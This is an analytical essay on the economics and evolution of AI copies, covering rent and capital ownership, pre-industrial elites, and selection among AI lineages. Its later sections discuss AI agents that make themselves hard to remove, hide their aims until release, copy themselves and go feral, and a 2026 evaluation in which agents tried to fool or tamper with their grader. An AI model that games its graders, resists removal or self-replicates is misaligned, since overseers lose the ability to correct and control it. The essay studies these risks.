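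### Why ownership matters more than legal freedom

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats humans and machines in the same way. Both supply labour, both absorb resources, whether food or electricity, and both multiply when they get more than they need to maintain themselves. They share an economy with a fixed input T, such as land:

Y = T^α × (A_h × L_h + A_m × L_m)^(1−α)

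L_h and L_m are the amounts of human and machine labour, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. At one extreme, humans own all of T and receive all the rent as well as their wages, while machines earn exactly their subsistence. Korinek notes that one could describe these machines either as human property or as "emancipated but broke". At the other extreme, machines own T and collect the rent.

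Even when humans own everything, they gain from running machines only if a machine produces more than 1/(1−α) times as much per unit of upkeep as a human does. If α is 0.5, the machine has to produce more than twice as much per unit of upkeep. The threshold is this high because humans can live partly on rent, whereas a machine has to cover its upkeep from its work alone.

If machine productivity keeps growing, human wages and the human population both shrink towards zero in this model. This doesn't happen if humans keep all the rent for themselves, if machines have no use for the resources that people live on, or if machines need some good that only human labour can produce. Machines don't need humans as customers, because they can produce for one another. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) compares the danger to what happened to horses. Horses and people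 benefited from each other for centuries, until tractors made horses useless on farms.

AI systems could come to own scarce resources legally if they were more productive or more patient than people. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek 2018) also lists illegal routes, including force, and gives computer viruses as an existing example of software that takes resources without owning any. The legal route would be closed to a model as long as its earnings belonged to the company that owns it.

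### Could people live on their capital?

Hanson expected ordinary humans to lose their jobs to emulations but still live well, because they would own most of the capital in a fast-growing economy. Caplan, summarizing the forecast on Econlib, writes that they would enjoy "immense prosperity" without contributing anything to production. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize to automate work, take a similar view of today's AI in *Life after work* (2025). They argue that most people will become much better off even as wages collapse, because wages are only one source of income.

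Who collects the surplus depends on who owns the capital. Trammell and Patel report that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% held no stocks in 2022. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for publicly traded stocks. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of it, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. In practice, income would probably be even more unequal, because poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to an automated economy.

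Inequality could then keep growing. The rich save more and can buy into young private companies that are closed to small investors. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel argue that accumulating capital used to lower its return and raise wages, because machines needed workers. This check on inequality ends once machines can do all the work.

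Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that capital's share of income would reach 100%. Investors have to earn enough to cover their machines' loss in value and to reward them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, capital keeps accumulating only while the next machine returns more than 33% a year. For accumulation to continue without limit, this has to hold however many machines there already are. Albrecht would expect accumulation to stop at some point, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%. This is a good objection to the claim that labour's share falls to zero, but people who own nothing could still end up with a much smaller share of income. If labour's share is 60% today, a fall to 20% would cut it by two-thirds.

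People who start with scarce assets may not keep them. Korinek and Stiglitz expect humans to be tempted to sell land and energy to AI systems that are more patient and can earn more from these assets. They suggest restricting such sales, which would create a kind of human "reservation", or paying people an income that rises with the price of scarce resources.

This all assumes that property rights survive. Caplan thought humans would be safe if the copies were robot-like, but not if they were like people. Emulations would live through years in a single day, so a small risk of conflict in each of their generations would add up quickly. With a 1% risk per emulation generation and 100 of those generations in one human generation, the chance of at least one conflict would be about 63%. Ben Thompson of the newsletter Stratechery objects more broadly that it is contradictory to imagine AI becoming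 dominant while property law stays the same, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*.

Korinek and Stiglitz reply in part that the people who enforce property rights have not always been the most intelligent, and that humans could threaten to switch the computers off. They concede that this might stop working if the gap in intelligence became as wide as that between adults and a two-year-old. Hanson's forecast is therefore most plausible for AI that stays under its owners' control, and in that case the people at risk of poverty are those who own no capital.

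### When rent turns into political power

Rent gives an owner money to spend on politics. The owner may also control who gets the scarce input, and taxing the rent leaves that control in place. In the example, a government could take the entire rent by taxing each slot $1.24 an hour. All 20,000 copies would keep running at the same pay, but the slot owner would still decide whose copies ran. Competition between owners weakens this control. If the slots belong to 50 rival firms, a customer turned away by one firm can go to another, unless the firms act together.

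Taxing rent does no economic damage as long as the supply of the scarce thing is fixed, which is why Korinek and Stiglitz favour taxes on land and similar inputs. The supply of hardware can grow, so a tax can limit it. If builders could add slots for $1 an hour, the number would grow to 100,000 without a tax, but the $1.24 tax would stop it at about 20,000. Albrecht makes the same point about capital in general. Savers who earn less after tax invest less, and workers with fewer machines earn lower wages. Trammell and Patel accept that a tax on capital would slow growth, but consider it worthwhile because taxes on natural resources can't raise more than the 5% or so of income that those resources earn. Workers could still gain overall if the payments funded by the tax were larger than the wages they lost, and this becomes easier as wages shrink.

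Governments may have trouble collecting such a tax, because capital can move. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax rate. If the investor sends all new investment to the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade at a 5% return, or after a year or less at a 100% return. A country that attracted most of the world's capital in this way might soon be too powerful for the others to punish.

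The more serious danger is that rent recipients might gain control of the state that is supposed to tax them. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) examines an unlikely but extreme case in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. According to one theory, democracy spread because industry depended on large numbers of workers who could organise. If so, people will lose political power once nobody needs their labour. Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to cause destruction, which may remain widely distributed. This is the weakest part of their essay, because they also note that a robotic army could make revolts much easier to suppress, and because a population that can bargain only by threatening disaster is in a worse position than one that can strike.

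Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource and sharing out its returns, which would spread the income but could leave control with whoever runs the state. Wide share ownership also spreads income without spreading much control. Korinek describes large technology companies as accumulating growing wealth while their shareholders have very limited control. A retired teacher with an index fund might live comfortably on the rent from compute and still have no say in which models the data centres run.

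## What agrarian economies near subsistence show about elites

For most of recorded history, most people were peasants who kept little beyond what they needed to live, and a small elite of landowners, officials and soldiers took much of what else they produced. These societies are the closest historical parallel to an economy of AI copies that earn only their running cost. They offer evidence on how much an elite can take from people near subsistence, how it gains the power to do so, and what can remove it.

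### How unequal a poor society can be

An elite can't keep taking the food its workers need to survive. Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson (2011), in *Pre-Industrial Inequality*, used this limit to derive a ceiling on inequality, which they call the inequality possibility frontier. They imagine a society of 100 people with a total income of 1,050 units, where each person needs 10 units to survive. If 99 people live on 10 units each, the remaining person can have 60.

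When everyone outside the elite earns the same, the Gini coefficient is the elite's share of income minus its share of the population. Here the ruler receives 5.7% of income and makes up 1% of the population, so the Gini is 0.047. If total income rises to 2,000 and the other 99 people still get 10 units each, the ruler gets 1,010 and the Gini rises to 0.495.

In general, let average income be a times subsistence. If the elite is tiny and takes the whole surplus, everyone else together receives 1/a of total income, so

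highest possible Gini = 1 − 1/a

This gives 0.33 when a is 1.5 and 0.67 when a is 3. A very poor society can't have a high Gini coefficient for long, however ruthless its rulers are.

Milanovic and colleagues estimated the Gini for 28 societies, from the Roman Empire in 14 CE to British India in 1947. For most of them they used social tables, which list the main classes with their numbers and average incomes. They divided each society's actual Gini by the highest Gini possible with everyone at or above subsistence, which they set at $300 a year in 1990 prices, and called the result the inequality extraction ratio. The table gives some of their estimates.

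| Society | Average income ÷ subsistence | Gini | Highest possible Gini | Extraction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire, 14 | 2.1 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 75% |
| England and Wales, 1290 | 2.1 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 69% |
| Mughal India, 1750 | 1.8 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 113% |
| England and Wales, 1759 | 5.9 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 55% |
| China, 1880 | 1.8 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 55% |
| Java, 1924 | 3.0 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 48% |
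| United States, 2000 | 77.7 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 40% |

The average extraction ratio for the 28 societies was 77%, compared with 44% for the modern countries that cover roughly the same territories. The average Ginis were much closer, at 0.46 and 0.41. England's Gini rose between 1290 and 1759, but its extraction ratio fell because the surplus grew faster than the amount the elite took from it.

These figures are rough. The table for China has only three classes, while the Tuscan census of 1427 covers almost 10,000 households. A ratio above 100%, as in Mughal India, means that either some of the numbers are wrong or part of the population was living below subsistence, which people can do only for a while.

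Later work has changed the details more than the overall picture. In *A comparison of income inequality in the Roman and Chinese Han empires*, Alfani, Bolla and Scheidel (2025) built their estimates region by region and put extraction at 69% in Rome around 165 CE, 80% in Han China around 2 CE and 89% in the Aztec Empire around 1492. Using 41 social tables, Milanovic (2018) found in *Towards an explanation of inequality in premodern societies* that elites extracted more in colonies and less in densely populated countries. The second result does not fit the expectation that crowding always strengthens owners against workers. Elites may have extracted less in these countries because dense populations are more dangerous to their rulers.

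### Why a low Gini can hide great power

If a society of a million people has an average income of 1.5 times subsistence and one ruler takes the whole surplus, the Gini coefficient is 0.33, lower than in the United States in 2000. But that ruler controls a third of everything the society produces, and nobody else has anything to spare for weapons, bribes or a bad harvest.

The Gini also barely changes with the number of people who share the surplus. If 10,000 nobles divided it equally, the Gini would still be 0.33, while the effective number of surplus holders would rise from 1 to 10,000. Similarly, in the earlier example with 20,000 hardware slots, rent takes about 55% of what the copies earn. If running costs count as the copies' income, the Gini for copies and owners together is about 0.55 whether the slots have one owner or 50.

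Rome, Han China and the Aztec Empire had similar Ginis (0.46, 0.48 and 0.50), and in each the poorest half of the population received about a quarter of all income. But according to Alfani and colleagues, the richest 1% took 19% of income in Rome, 26% in Han China and 42% in the Aztec Empire. Knowing how poor the typical worker is therefore reveals little about how concentrated power is at the top.

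### How elites got hold of the surplus

The frontier shows how much an elite could take but doesn't explain how a group comes to take it. *The Origins of Inequality* (Dow and Reed 2009) attributes the rise of elites to the closing of land to outsiders. Its model requires sites of unequal quality, a way to keep outsiders off a site, rising productivity in farming or foraging, and a population that grows until it absorbs the gains.

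Suppose that n workers on a fertile site produce 20 × √n sacks of grain, and that anyone can get 2 sacks elsewhere. While the site is open, people keep arriving until 100 workers share the grain at 2 sacks each, so the good land makes nobody better off. Now four people fence it and guard it full time. They hire workers at 2 sacks each for as long as one more worker adds more than that, and stop at 25. The site yields 100 sacks, of which the workers get 50 and the four guards split the rest, 12.5 each.

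As the population grows, other groups fence the next-best sites and everyone else crowds onto the land that remains. If people there can get only 1 sack each, the four guards can hire 100 workers at 1 sack each and keep 25 sacks apiece. Their income has doubled only because their workers' alternatives have become worse. In this model, the guards need enough people to hold the fence, but they don't have to be stronger or cleverer than the people they exclude.

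Archaeologists have tested parts of this account by measuring houses, assuming that richer households lived in bigger ones. *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies* (Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues, 2025) compared 47,019 dwellings at 1,173 sites. Lasting inequality typically appeared more than a thousand years after farming began. It was greater where land rather than labour limited production, and in settlements at the top of a regional hierarchy.

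Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality*, found an average Gini for house size of 0.24 at 734 sites where labour was the scarce input and 0.39 at 442 sites where land was. They argue that the difference arises because parents can leave land to their children, but not their own strength or most of their alliances.

The option to leave also seems to have mattered. Kohler, Bird and colleagues (2023) found in *Wealth inequality in the prehispanic northern US Southwest* that differences in house size in Pueblo societies were larger when less unoccupied farmland remained. Dow and Reed's model would predict this, because workers who can leave are harder to underpay.

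Scarce land explains only part of the record. The worldwide statistical model in the 2025 study of dwellings accounts for about a third of the variation between sites. In *Can Marshall plus Malthus explain the evolution of ancient societies*, a critical review of a later book by Dow and Reed, Bowles and Bogaard (2023) note that political elites appeared on average 3.1 millennia after the first farmers, and states 4.8 millennia after. Population pressure may have taken that long to build in some places, but customs also delayed the rise of elites. Kohler and his co-authors infer that small communities had ways of enforcing equality that broke down as societies grew. Bogaard and colleagues found that collective government narrowed the gap between land-limited and labour-limited societies in Europe, South America and parts of Asia, but not in Mesoamerica or North America.

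A different explanation for hierarchy is that some crops are easier to tax than others. Farmers have to harvest wheat or barley within a few weeks and then store it for months, so a tax collector knows when to come and what to take. Cassava is harder to collect because it can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat it and rots soon after harvest. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and colleagues, 2019) used several datasets covering thousands of years to show that growing cereals led to hierarchy, while more productive land had no similar effect. It also found that societies that lived on roots and tubers had about as little hierarchy as societies that didn't farm.

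If this is right, an elite's power depends less on the size of the surplus than on how easily someone can find and seize it. Compute is more like wheat than cassava in this respect. A large data centre stays in one place, uses a lot of electricity and stops working when somebody cuts the supply. That makes its output easy for an owner to control and for a government to tax or confiscate.

### The Black Death as a test

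The plague that reached Europe in 1347 killed at least a third of the population within a few years. This made labour scarce and land plentiful, reversing the Malthusian squeeze. If supply and demand alone determined how much workers got, peasants everywhere should have gained.

In England, Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level with the Statute of Labourers of 1351, but employers competed for workers anyway. Real wages in the following century were far higher than before the Black Death, and serfdom had largely disappeared by 1500. East of the Elbe, by contrast, landowners in Prussia, Poland and Russia took away peasants' right to leave and demanded more unpaid work over the next three centuries. Russia's law code of 1649 bound peasants to their lords permanently.

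The economist Evsey Domar explained the eastern outcome in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970). He argued that a society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but not all three. If peasants may leave and good land is free, nobody will work for a landlord for less than they could earn on their own farm, so the landlord gets no rent. Landlords can then survive only by taking away the peasants' right to leave, rather than by closing off the land as the elite does in Dow and Reed's model.

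By this logic England should have brought serfdom back after 1350, and Domar admitted that the case was a problem. Scarce labour strengthens workers' bargaining position by making them more expensive to hire, but it also increases the gain from coercing them, so some other factor must determine which effect is stronger.

The historian Robert Brenner argued in *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe* (1976) that the balance of power between lords and peasants explained why serfdom declined in western Europe but tightened in the east. In his account, western villages had long experience of running their own affairs and resisting their lords together, while eastern villages were often newer and lords had led their settlement. The article started a long dispute. Michael Postan and John Hatcher defended the importance of population, and Heide Wunder argued that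 villages in eastern Germany also had strong communal institutions.

The comparison is imperfect because much of the eastern tightening came a century or more after the plague, when lords there could also profit by selling grain to western cities. But the divergence is still good evidence that the scarcity of labour alone does not determine the distribution of power.

Copying makes labour ever more plentiful, whereas the plague made it scarce. Domar's reasoning then implies that owners have little need for coercion, which is also the conclusion of Hanson's argument about slavery. The end of legal bondage would therefore be weak evidence that copies, or people competing with them, had gained any power.

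### Whether rich families multiplied

This section has so far treated the elite as a class, but power may also concentrate in family lines. Gregory Clark, an economic historian, argued in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that wealthy families slowly replaced poor ones in pre-industrial England. In wills from around 1600, the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. The number of good positions hardly grew, so many children of the rich had to move down the social scale, and their descendants filled the lower ranks. Clark suggested that they passed on habits such as patience and hard work, through upbringing or genes, and that this helped prepare England for the Industrial Revolution.

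The difference in family size has held up better than Clark's conclusion. Wills leave out people with nothing to bequeath. *Childlessness, celibacy and net fertility in pre-industrial England* (David de la Croix, Eric Schneider and Jacob Weisdorf, 2019) found that the middle ranks left the most descendants once people who never married or had no children were counted. The economists Deirdre McCloskey and Samuel Bowles each objected that children resemble their parents too weakly for Clark's mechanism to work. A rich man's great-grandchildren would be close to average in patience or any other trait that had made him rich.

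This last objection is serious for human families but has little force for software, because an exact copy has all of the original's abilities, and so does a copy of that copy. But copies wouldn't automatically inherit property. English heirs received land along with the traits, though they often had to divide the land. When a company owns the copies, a lineage can multiply a millionfold without any of its members acquiring anything.

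### Whether elites stayed united

An elite may become harder to hold together as it grows. The sociologist Jack Goldstone argued this in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991). When population grows faster than output, wages fall and rents rise, so landowners prosper and their families multiply. More people from the middle ranks also become rich enough to seek a place among them, but the number of offices and estates doesn't keep up. Disappointed candidates form rival factions just when rising prices are emptying the treasury and hungry labourers are ready to follow a leader. Goldstone used this combination to explain both the English Civil War and the fall of China's Ming dynasty in 1644, and took rising enrolment at English universities before the war as a sign of competition for elite positions.

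Peter Turchin calls the surplus of candidates "elite overproduction". In *Secular Cycles* (2009), he and Sergey Nefedov traced it through repeated cycles of growth and breakdown in England, France, Rome and Russia.

Critics doubt that such different upheavals had a common cause. Conrad Russell's account of the English Civil War gives more weight to religious division and the difficulty of ruling three kingdoms at once. The sociologist Dingxin Zhao has objected that people change their strategies far more flexibly than the animals in ecologists' models. Surplus elites are also hard to measure, because nobody can count them without first deciding how many a society has room for, and it is tempting to decide this after the revolt has happened.

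It is easier to defend the weaker claim that an elite living off subsistence workers doesn't automatically act as one party. In imperial China, emperors and their officials struggled over power for centuries. *Long-term wage inequality in imperial China* connects this struggle with a long decline in wage inequality, and finds that rebellions and wars narrowed pay gaps further because emperors paid their armies before their officials. But when agrarian elites fought one another, the winners usually took over the estates and tax rolls and kept collecting rents and taxes. The number of ruling factions could change several times in a century without peasants keeping more of the harvest.

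### Where copies differ from peasants

Milanovic and colleagues note that elites stopped short of taking the whole surplus partly because they feared revolt and partly because policing was costly. The Aztec provinces that rebelled and joined the Spaniards were those from which the empire extracted most, and Alfani and colleagues suggest that heavy extraction also made Han China more vulnerable to the famines and uprisings that followed. An AI copy that runs on its owner's machine is in a far weaker position to revolt, since the owner can stop it, inspect its memory or replace it with an earlier version. Policing also costs less if AI systems do the guarding.

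Peasants' other defence was to flee, and Dow and Reed's model depends on this. Copies could flee only if they could get control of unguarded compute, the equivalent of open land. They could then run without paying an owner, and owners would have Domar's reason for restricting their movement.

Rulers also needed peasants as soldiers and taxpayers. Even a greedy landlord had to leave his workers enough to eat, and the inequality possibility frontier is calculated from that minimum. Owners of copies have the same reason to pay for electricity and hardware, but not to feed humans whose work they no longer need. Agrarian history therefore understates the risk to those people, whose subsistence would have to come from law, property or charity.

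The agrarian comparison may be too gloomy in another respect. Kohler, Green and Ortman (2026), in *Kuznets at -7000*, found that typical house sizes grew slowly over nine millennia, which is hard to reconcile with a strict Malthusian account in which population growth cancels every improvement. More importantly, a family that held the best fields could live on the rent for generations without improving them, because nobody could make much new land. Rent on compute is less secure because rivals can build more hardware. Chips, unlike land, also need replacing every few years, and each replacement gives competitors an opening.

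## When natural selection acts on AI agents and when their makers choose

A rich family in pre-industrial England could multiply because it held land. A lineage of AI agents multiplies when its owner runs more copies or, as may soon be possible, when the copies find their own machines to run on. Biologists can describe both ways of multiplying AI agents as natural selection, since some variants spread while others disappear, but the two favour different traits and benefit different parties.

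### The conditions for selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the usual conditions for natural selection in 1970. The members of a population must differ (variation), descendants must resemble their parents (heredity), and some variants must leave more descendants than others because of their differences (differential copying). These conditions don't require genes. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI meets all three and that heredity doesn't require copying. A model trained from scratch still inherits something if its developer reuses the design, data and training environments that worked before.

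Exact copies of one model's weights don't vary, so they don't meet the first condition for natural selection, however fast they spread. Different models do vary, and a successful one usually gets a successor, but developers often redesign so much that the two are only distantly related.

Natural selection better describes fine-tuned variants, which are models that somebody has trained further for a particular purpose, often by adding a small file of adjustments called an adapter. When the weights are public, anyone can start from a popular variant and pass its changes on to a new one. Developers also merge variants and borrow one another's ideas, so a variant can inherit from several others.

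Prompts, the standing instructions an agent receives before it starts work, are even easier to vary and pass on. A company that rewrites the prompts of its most profitable agents and discards the other prompts is running a selection process without changing the weights.

The clearest case of selection among AI agents is in agent software. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research system, picks an agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite the agent's code, and tests the new version on programming problems. Versions that do well become parents of later ones.

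*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why AI agents that pass on what they learn could adapt faster than organisms do. Under Darwinian evolution, inherited behaviour is fixed, so a population adapts only when individuals with suitable behaviour multiply. If these individuals are rare at first, adaptation can take arbitrarily long. A lineage whose members can pass on what they learn doesn't have to wait for such individuals to multiply. Agents that also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best adapt fastest, if learning works well enough.

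### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

Hendrycks bases his argument on the premises that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. "Selfish" here describes effects and implies no intention. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so the tendency to kill cubs spreads without any malice.

On this account, companies and armed forces will adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, and will sometimes lose to it. Supervision takes time, so a firm whose agent has made no visible mistakes for months will stop checking its work. Agents that make themselves hard to remove will stay in use longer. One careful developer can't prevent this, because customers can go to a less careful one. Once AI systems design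 their own successors, the original makers' intentions matter less and less.

Competition can override the wishes of a single developer, but whether selfish variants win depends on who decides which variants get copied.

### The comparison with domestic animals

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but note that dog breeding does too. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and aggressive animals often die without offspring. Selection in this broad sense can therefore produce the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks establishes natural selection in the broad sense, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, which no intelligent agent guides.

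Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. Today's AI models are fully domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, release and retire. An AI system would "go feral" if it began copying itself without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that many generations of competition among feral systems could produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off.

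A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs for fighting, and an army could select AI for its ability to kill while keeping full control over copying.

An AI that understood its makers' criteria might also hide its real aims until after its release. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent with such a plan would already be selfish, so the plan can't explain how selection made it selfish. This fairly defends their claim about evolution, but it is little reassurance if training can produce such an agent in some other way.

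### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

*Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, is a warning from two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. These correspond closely to domestication and ferality.

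Müller and colleagues doubt that AI breeders can keep control as animal breeders have. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but AI developers select for intelligence, which might help a system deceive them. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that harm doesn't require great intelligence, since the rabies virus has none and still manipulates its hosts.

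Boudry answered in PNAS with *Domesticated, not feral*, a condensed version of his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* The earlier essay notes that chess programs now far outplay grandmasters and are no harder to control. It also disputes the claim that the Darwin Gödel Machine is moving towards an ecosystem, because people chose the programming tests that determine which of its agents reproduce. The chess point is the weaker of the two, because a chess program's skill is useless outside chess, whereas an agent that is good at finding software flaws could use that skill to escape. Boudry is right, though, that being able to escape doesn't give a system any reason to try.

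In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a fault appears once in a million tasks, a developer that runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but a million copies doing one task a day each would produce it about once a day. Boudry's rejoinder, *What Does AI Want?*, grants the risk and notes that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

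The two sides agree on a good deal:

- Lewontin's conditions can hold under human breeding as well as in the wild, and the two are fundamentally different.
- Evolution outside human control would be dangerous, and nobody should release self-replicating agents.
- Such agents would be hard to eradicate, because an incomplete purge spares those best at evading it, as antibiotics spare resistant bacteria.

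Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues about how close the danger is and how bad it would be. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI hunting feral AI. Müller and colleagues think the possible collapse of society justifies acting before the evidence is complete, and note that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study Anthropic published in October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimate that small models may be only months away from copying themselves across everyday internet-connected devices, with a doubling time of days.

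That estimate weakens the "not yet" in Boudry's position, but for self-copying agents to evolve, the copies would also need to differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how well they spread.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to be able to measure how evolvable an AI system is. Regulators would check whether the system can create new instances by itself, whether its prompts, memories, adapters or code persist from one version to the next, what causes these to vary, what pressures select among them, and what access the system has to the outside world. Developers would record which versions descend from which. This is more useful than asking whether AI in general is domesticated, because a system may have some of these properties and lack others. But the proposed thresholds are mostly prohibitions and required safeguards, and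 they don't specify how much variation or persistence would be too much.

### Does the market select blindly?

Hendrycks's argument could still hold despite the comparison with dogs if competition left developers no real choice about which traits to select in AI agents. Boudry and Friederich respond with two industries that became safer while companies competed. Airlines attract passengers partly through their safety records, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although early critics expected competition to make reactors less safe.

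Both examples depend on customers, regulators or courts punishing danger. Airline passengers care whether the plane crashes because they are on it. The buyer of an AI agent may care much less about harm to a stranger, and then only law or reputation makes the developer care. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate because it has many uses and is opaque, but see no reason why this should favour selfishness.

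Müller and colleagues object that developers aren't the only ones selecting. A company may breed for docility, but platforms then select for engagement or for evading filters, and adversaries select for the ability to attack. Boudry replies that selection by many different people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers with different preferences produced the crop varieties of the Middle Ages, and varied preferences make it less likely that all AI will converge on one dangerous type. This reply holds where buyers want different things, but nearly all of them want agents that are cheap, capable and able to work with little supervision, so their choices push those traits in the same direction.

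A better comparison may be what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people gradually change a breed without planning to, by keeping their favourite animals. Markets can do this too. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, found that payment rules alone changed a trait that nobody had priced. Market selection is therefore only partly blind, since buyers see price and performance but may miss other traits that change along with them. Unlike a feral system, though, a harmful product still needs someone to run it, who can stop running it.

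Deliberate selection goes wrong in a similar way when the test measures the wrong thing. In Lo and Zhao's model, one of two actions succeeds in each generation, and the first succeeds with probability p. Agents that choose the wrong action leave no descendants. If a fraction f of a lineage takes the first action, the lineage grows fastest when f equals p. Otherwise, the expected loss of logarithmic growth per generation is

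loss = p × ln(p / f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − f))

Suppose p is 0.8 but the test rewards agents for splitting evenly between the two actions. The loss at f = 0.5 is about 0.19, so the lineage's growth factor in each generation is typically 18% smaller than it could be. After ten generations, the lineage is about a seventh of the size it might have been. Testing more variants brings the agents to the even split sooner, while their test scores keep improving. Selection on real results can eventually correct the error, but perhaps slowly.

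### Who gains when a lineage spreads

In the earlier example with 20,000 hardware slots, suppose a developer fine-tunes a variant whose work is worth 10% more. Slot owners switch to it, and soon nearly every running copy belongs to that branch of the lineage. Its copies still keep nothing, and the gain goes to the developer if nobody can match the variant, and otherwise to slot owners or customers. Humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals, according to Boudry and Friederich, but cattle haven't gained any power from their numbers. A domesticated AI lineage could likewise account for most running copies without gaining power.

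Publishing an agent's weights lets other people copy it, but people still control the copying. If copies could obtain machines and copy themselves without permission, they could use whatever compute they earned or stole to run more copies. The traits that spread would be those that help agents win compute and prevent their removal, whether or not those traits were useful to anyone else. The lineage's share of compute would then measure its own power instead of its owner's. Boudry and Friederich suggest that sufficiently intelligent agents would plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. In that case, power would lie with whichever agents set the criteria for that development.

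Control could also pass gradually from people to lineages. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* examines lineages whose copies share weights and infrastructure, so they can all fail at once. If people are more likely to restart the copies that have served them well, selection can favour helpfulness, even though helping uses resources that a copy could have used to spread. Selection no longer favours helpfulness in this way if people can't tell which copies were helpful, or if the lineage becomes good enough at restarting itself.

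People may also stop checking, because whoever checks does the work while everyone shares the benefit. Harsher penalties can't reliably replace checking, because when checks are imperfect, penalties can favour copies that only look compliant or that evade control. During an OpenAI evaluation in 2026, for instance, many of the actions taken by about 1,200 agents were aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. In the model, even when restrictions make agents helpful, that helpfulness fades after the restrictions end unless people keep rewarding it.

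## How quickly a faster-growing lineage takes over

Whether markets, breeders or blind selection favour a lineage, the time it needs to spread depends strongly on how much faster it grows than its rivals and only weakly on how rare it is at the start.

### Two exponential lineages

Suppose that lineage B grows exponentially at rate r, and that lineage A grows faster by a fraction s, at rate r × (1 + s). If they start with A₀ and B₀ copies, the odds between them after time t are

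A / B = (A₀ / B₀) × e^(s × r × t)

The growth the two lineages share cancels out, so the odds grow at the difference between their growth rates, s × r. They double once every 1/s doublings of B.

A share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and a share of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. To get from one to the other, the odds have to rise 99 × 99 = 9,801-fold, which is about 13.3 doublings. This gives

takeover time ≈ 13.3 / s doublings of the slower lineage

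With a 50% advantage, the takeover takes 27 doublings of B. With 10% it takes 133, and with 1% it takes 1,326. If B doubles once a year, these are also the times in years. Starting from one copy in a million instead of one in a hundred only doubles the time.

The observable universe doesn't have enough atoms for that many doublings. About 266 doublings turn one unit into 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in it. Over 266 doublings, a 1% advantage raises a lineage's share from 1% to about 6%, and any advantage below 5% is too small to complete the takeover. But a copy needs much more than one atom. A population starting with a billion one-kilogram machines would use up all the atoms after about 150 doublings, which raises the minimum advantage to about 9%. So a small advantage can't decide the outcome while total resources are still growing.

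Even with a 50% advantage, A reaches 99% only after B has multiplied about 96-million-fold. That is more than the eight-million-fold growth in computing capacity that Restrepo's distant scenario required.

The advantage also has to last. If B doubles every six months and A grows 50% faster for a year before rivals catch up, the odds only double, and a 1% share becomes 2%. Open-weight models already catch up with the leaders in about a year, so differences in growth rate alone are unlikely to give one of today's lineages nearly everything.

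### When the market is full

Once all the hardware is in use, A can add a copy only by taking a machine from B. The rule for the odds still holds, because the ratio of two populations always changes at the difference between their current growth rates, whatever happens to the total, as Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001) point out in *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators*. Replacement can continue long after expansion has stopped, so a small advantage has time to compound. If A wins 1% more machines per existing copy than B each time owners reassign them, A goes from 1% to 99% of the machines in 924 rounds.

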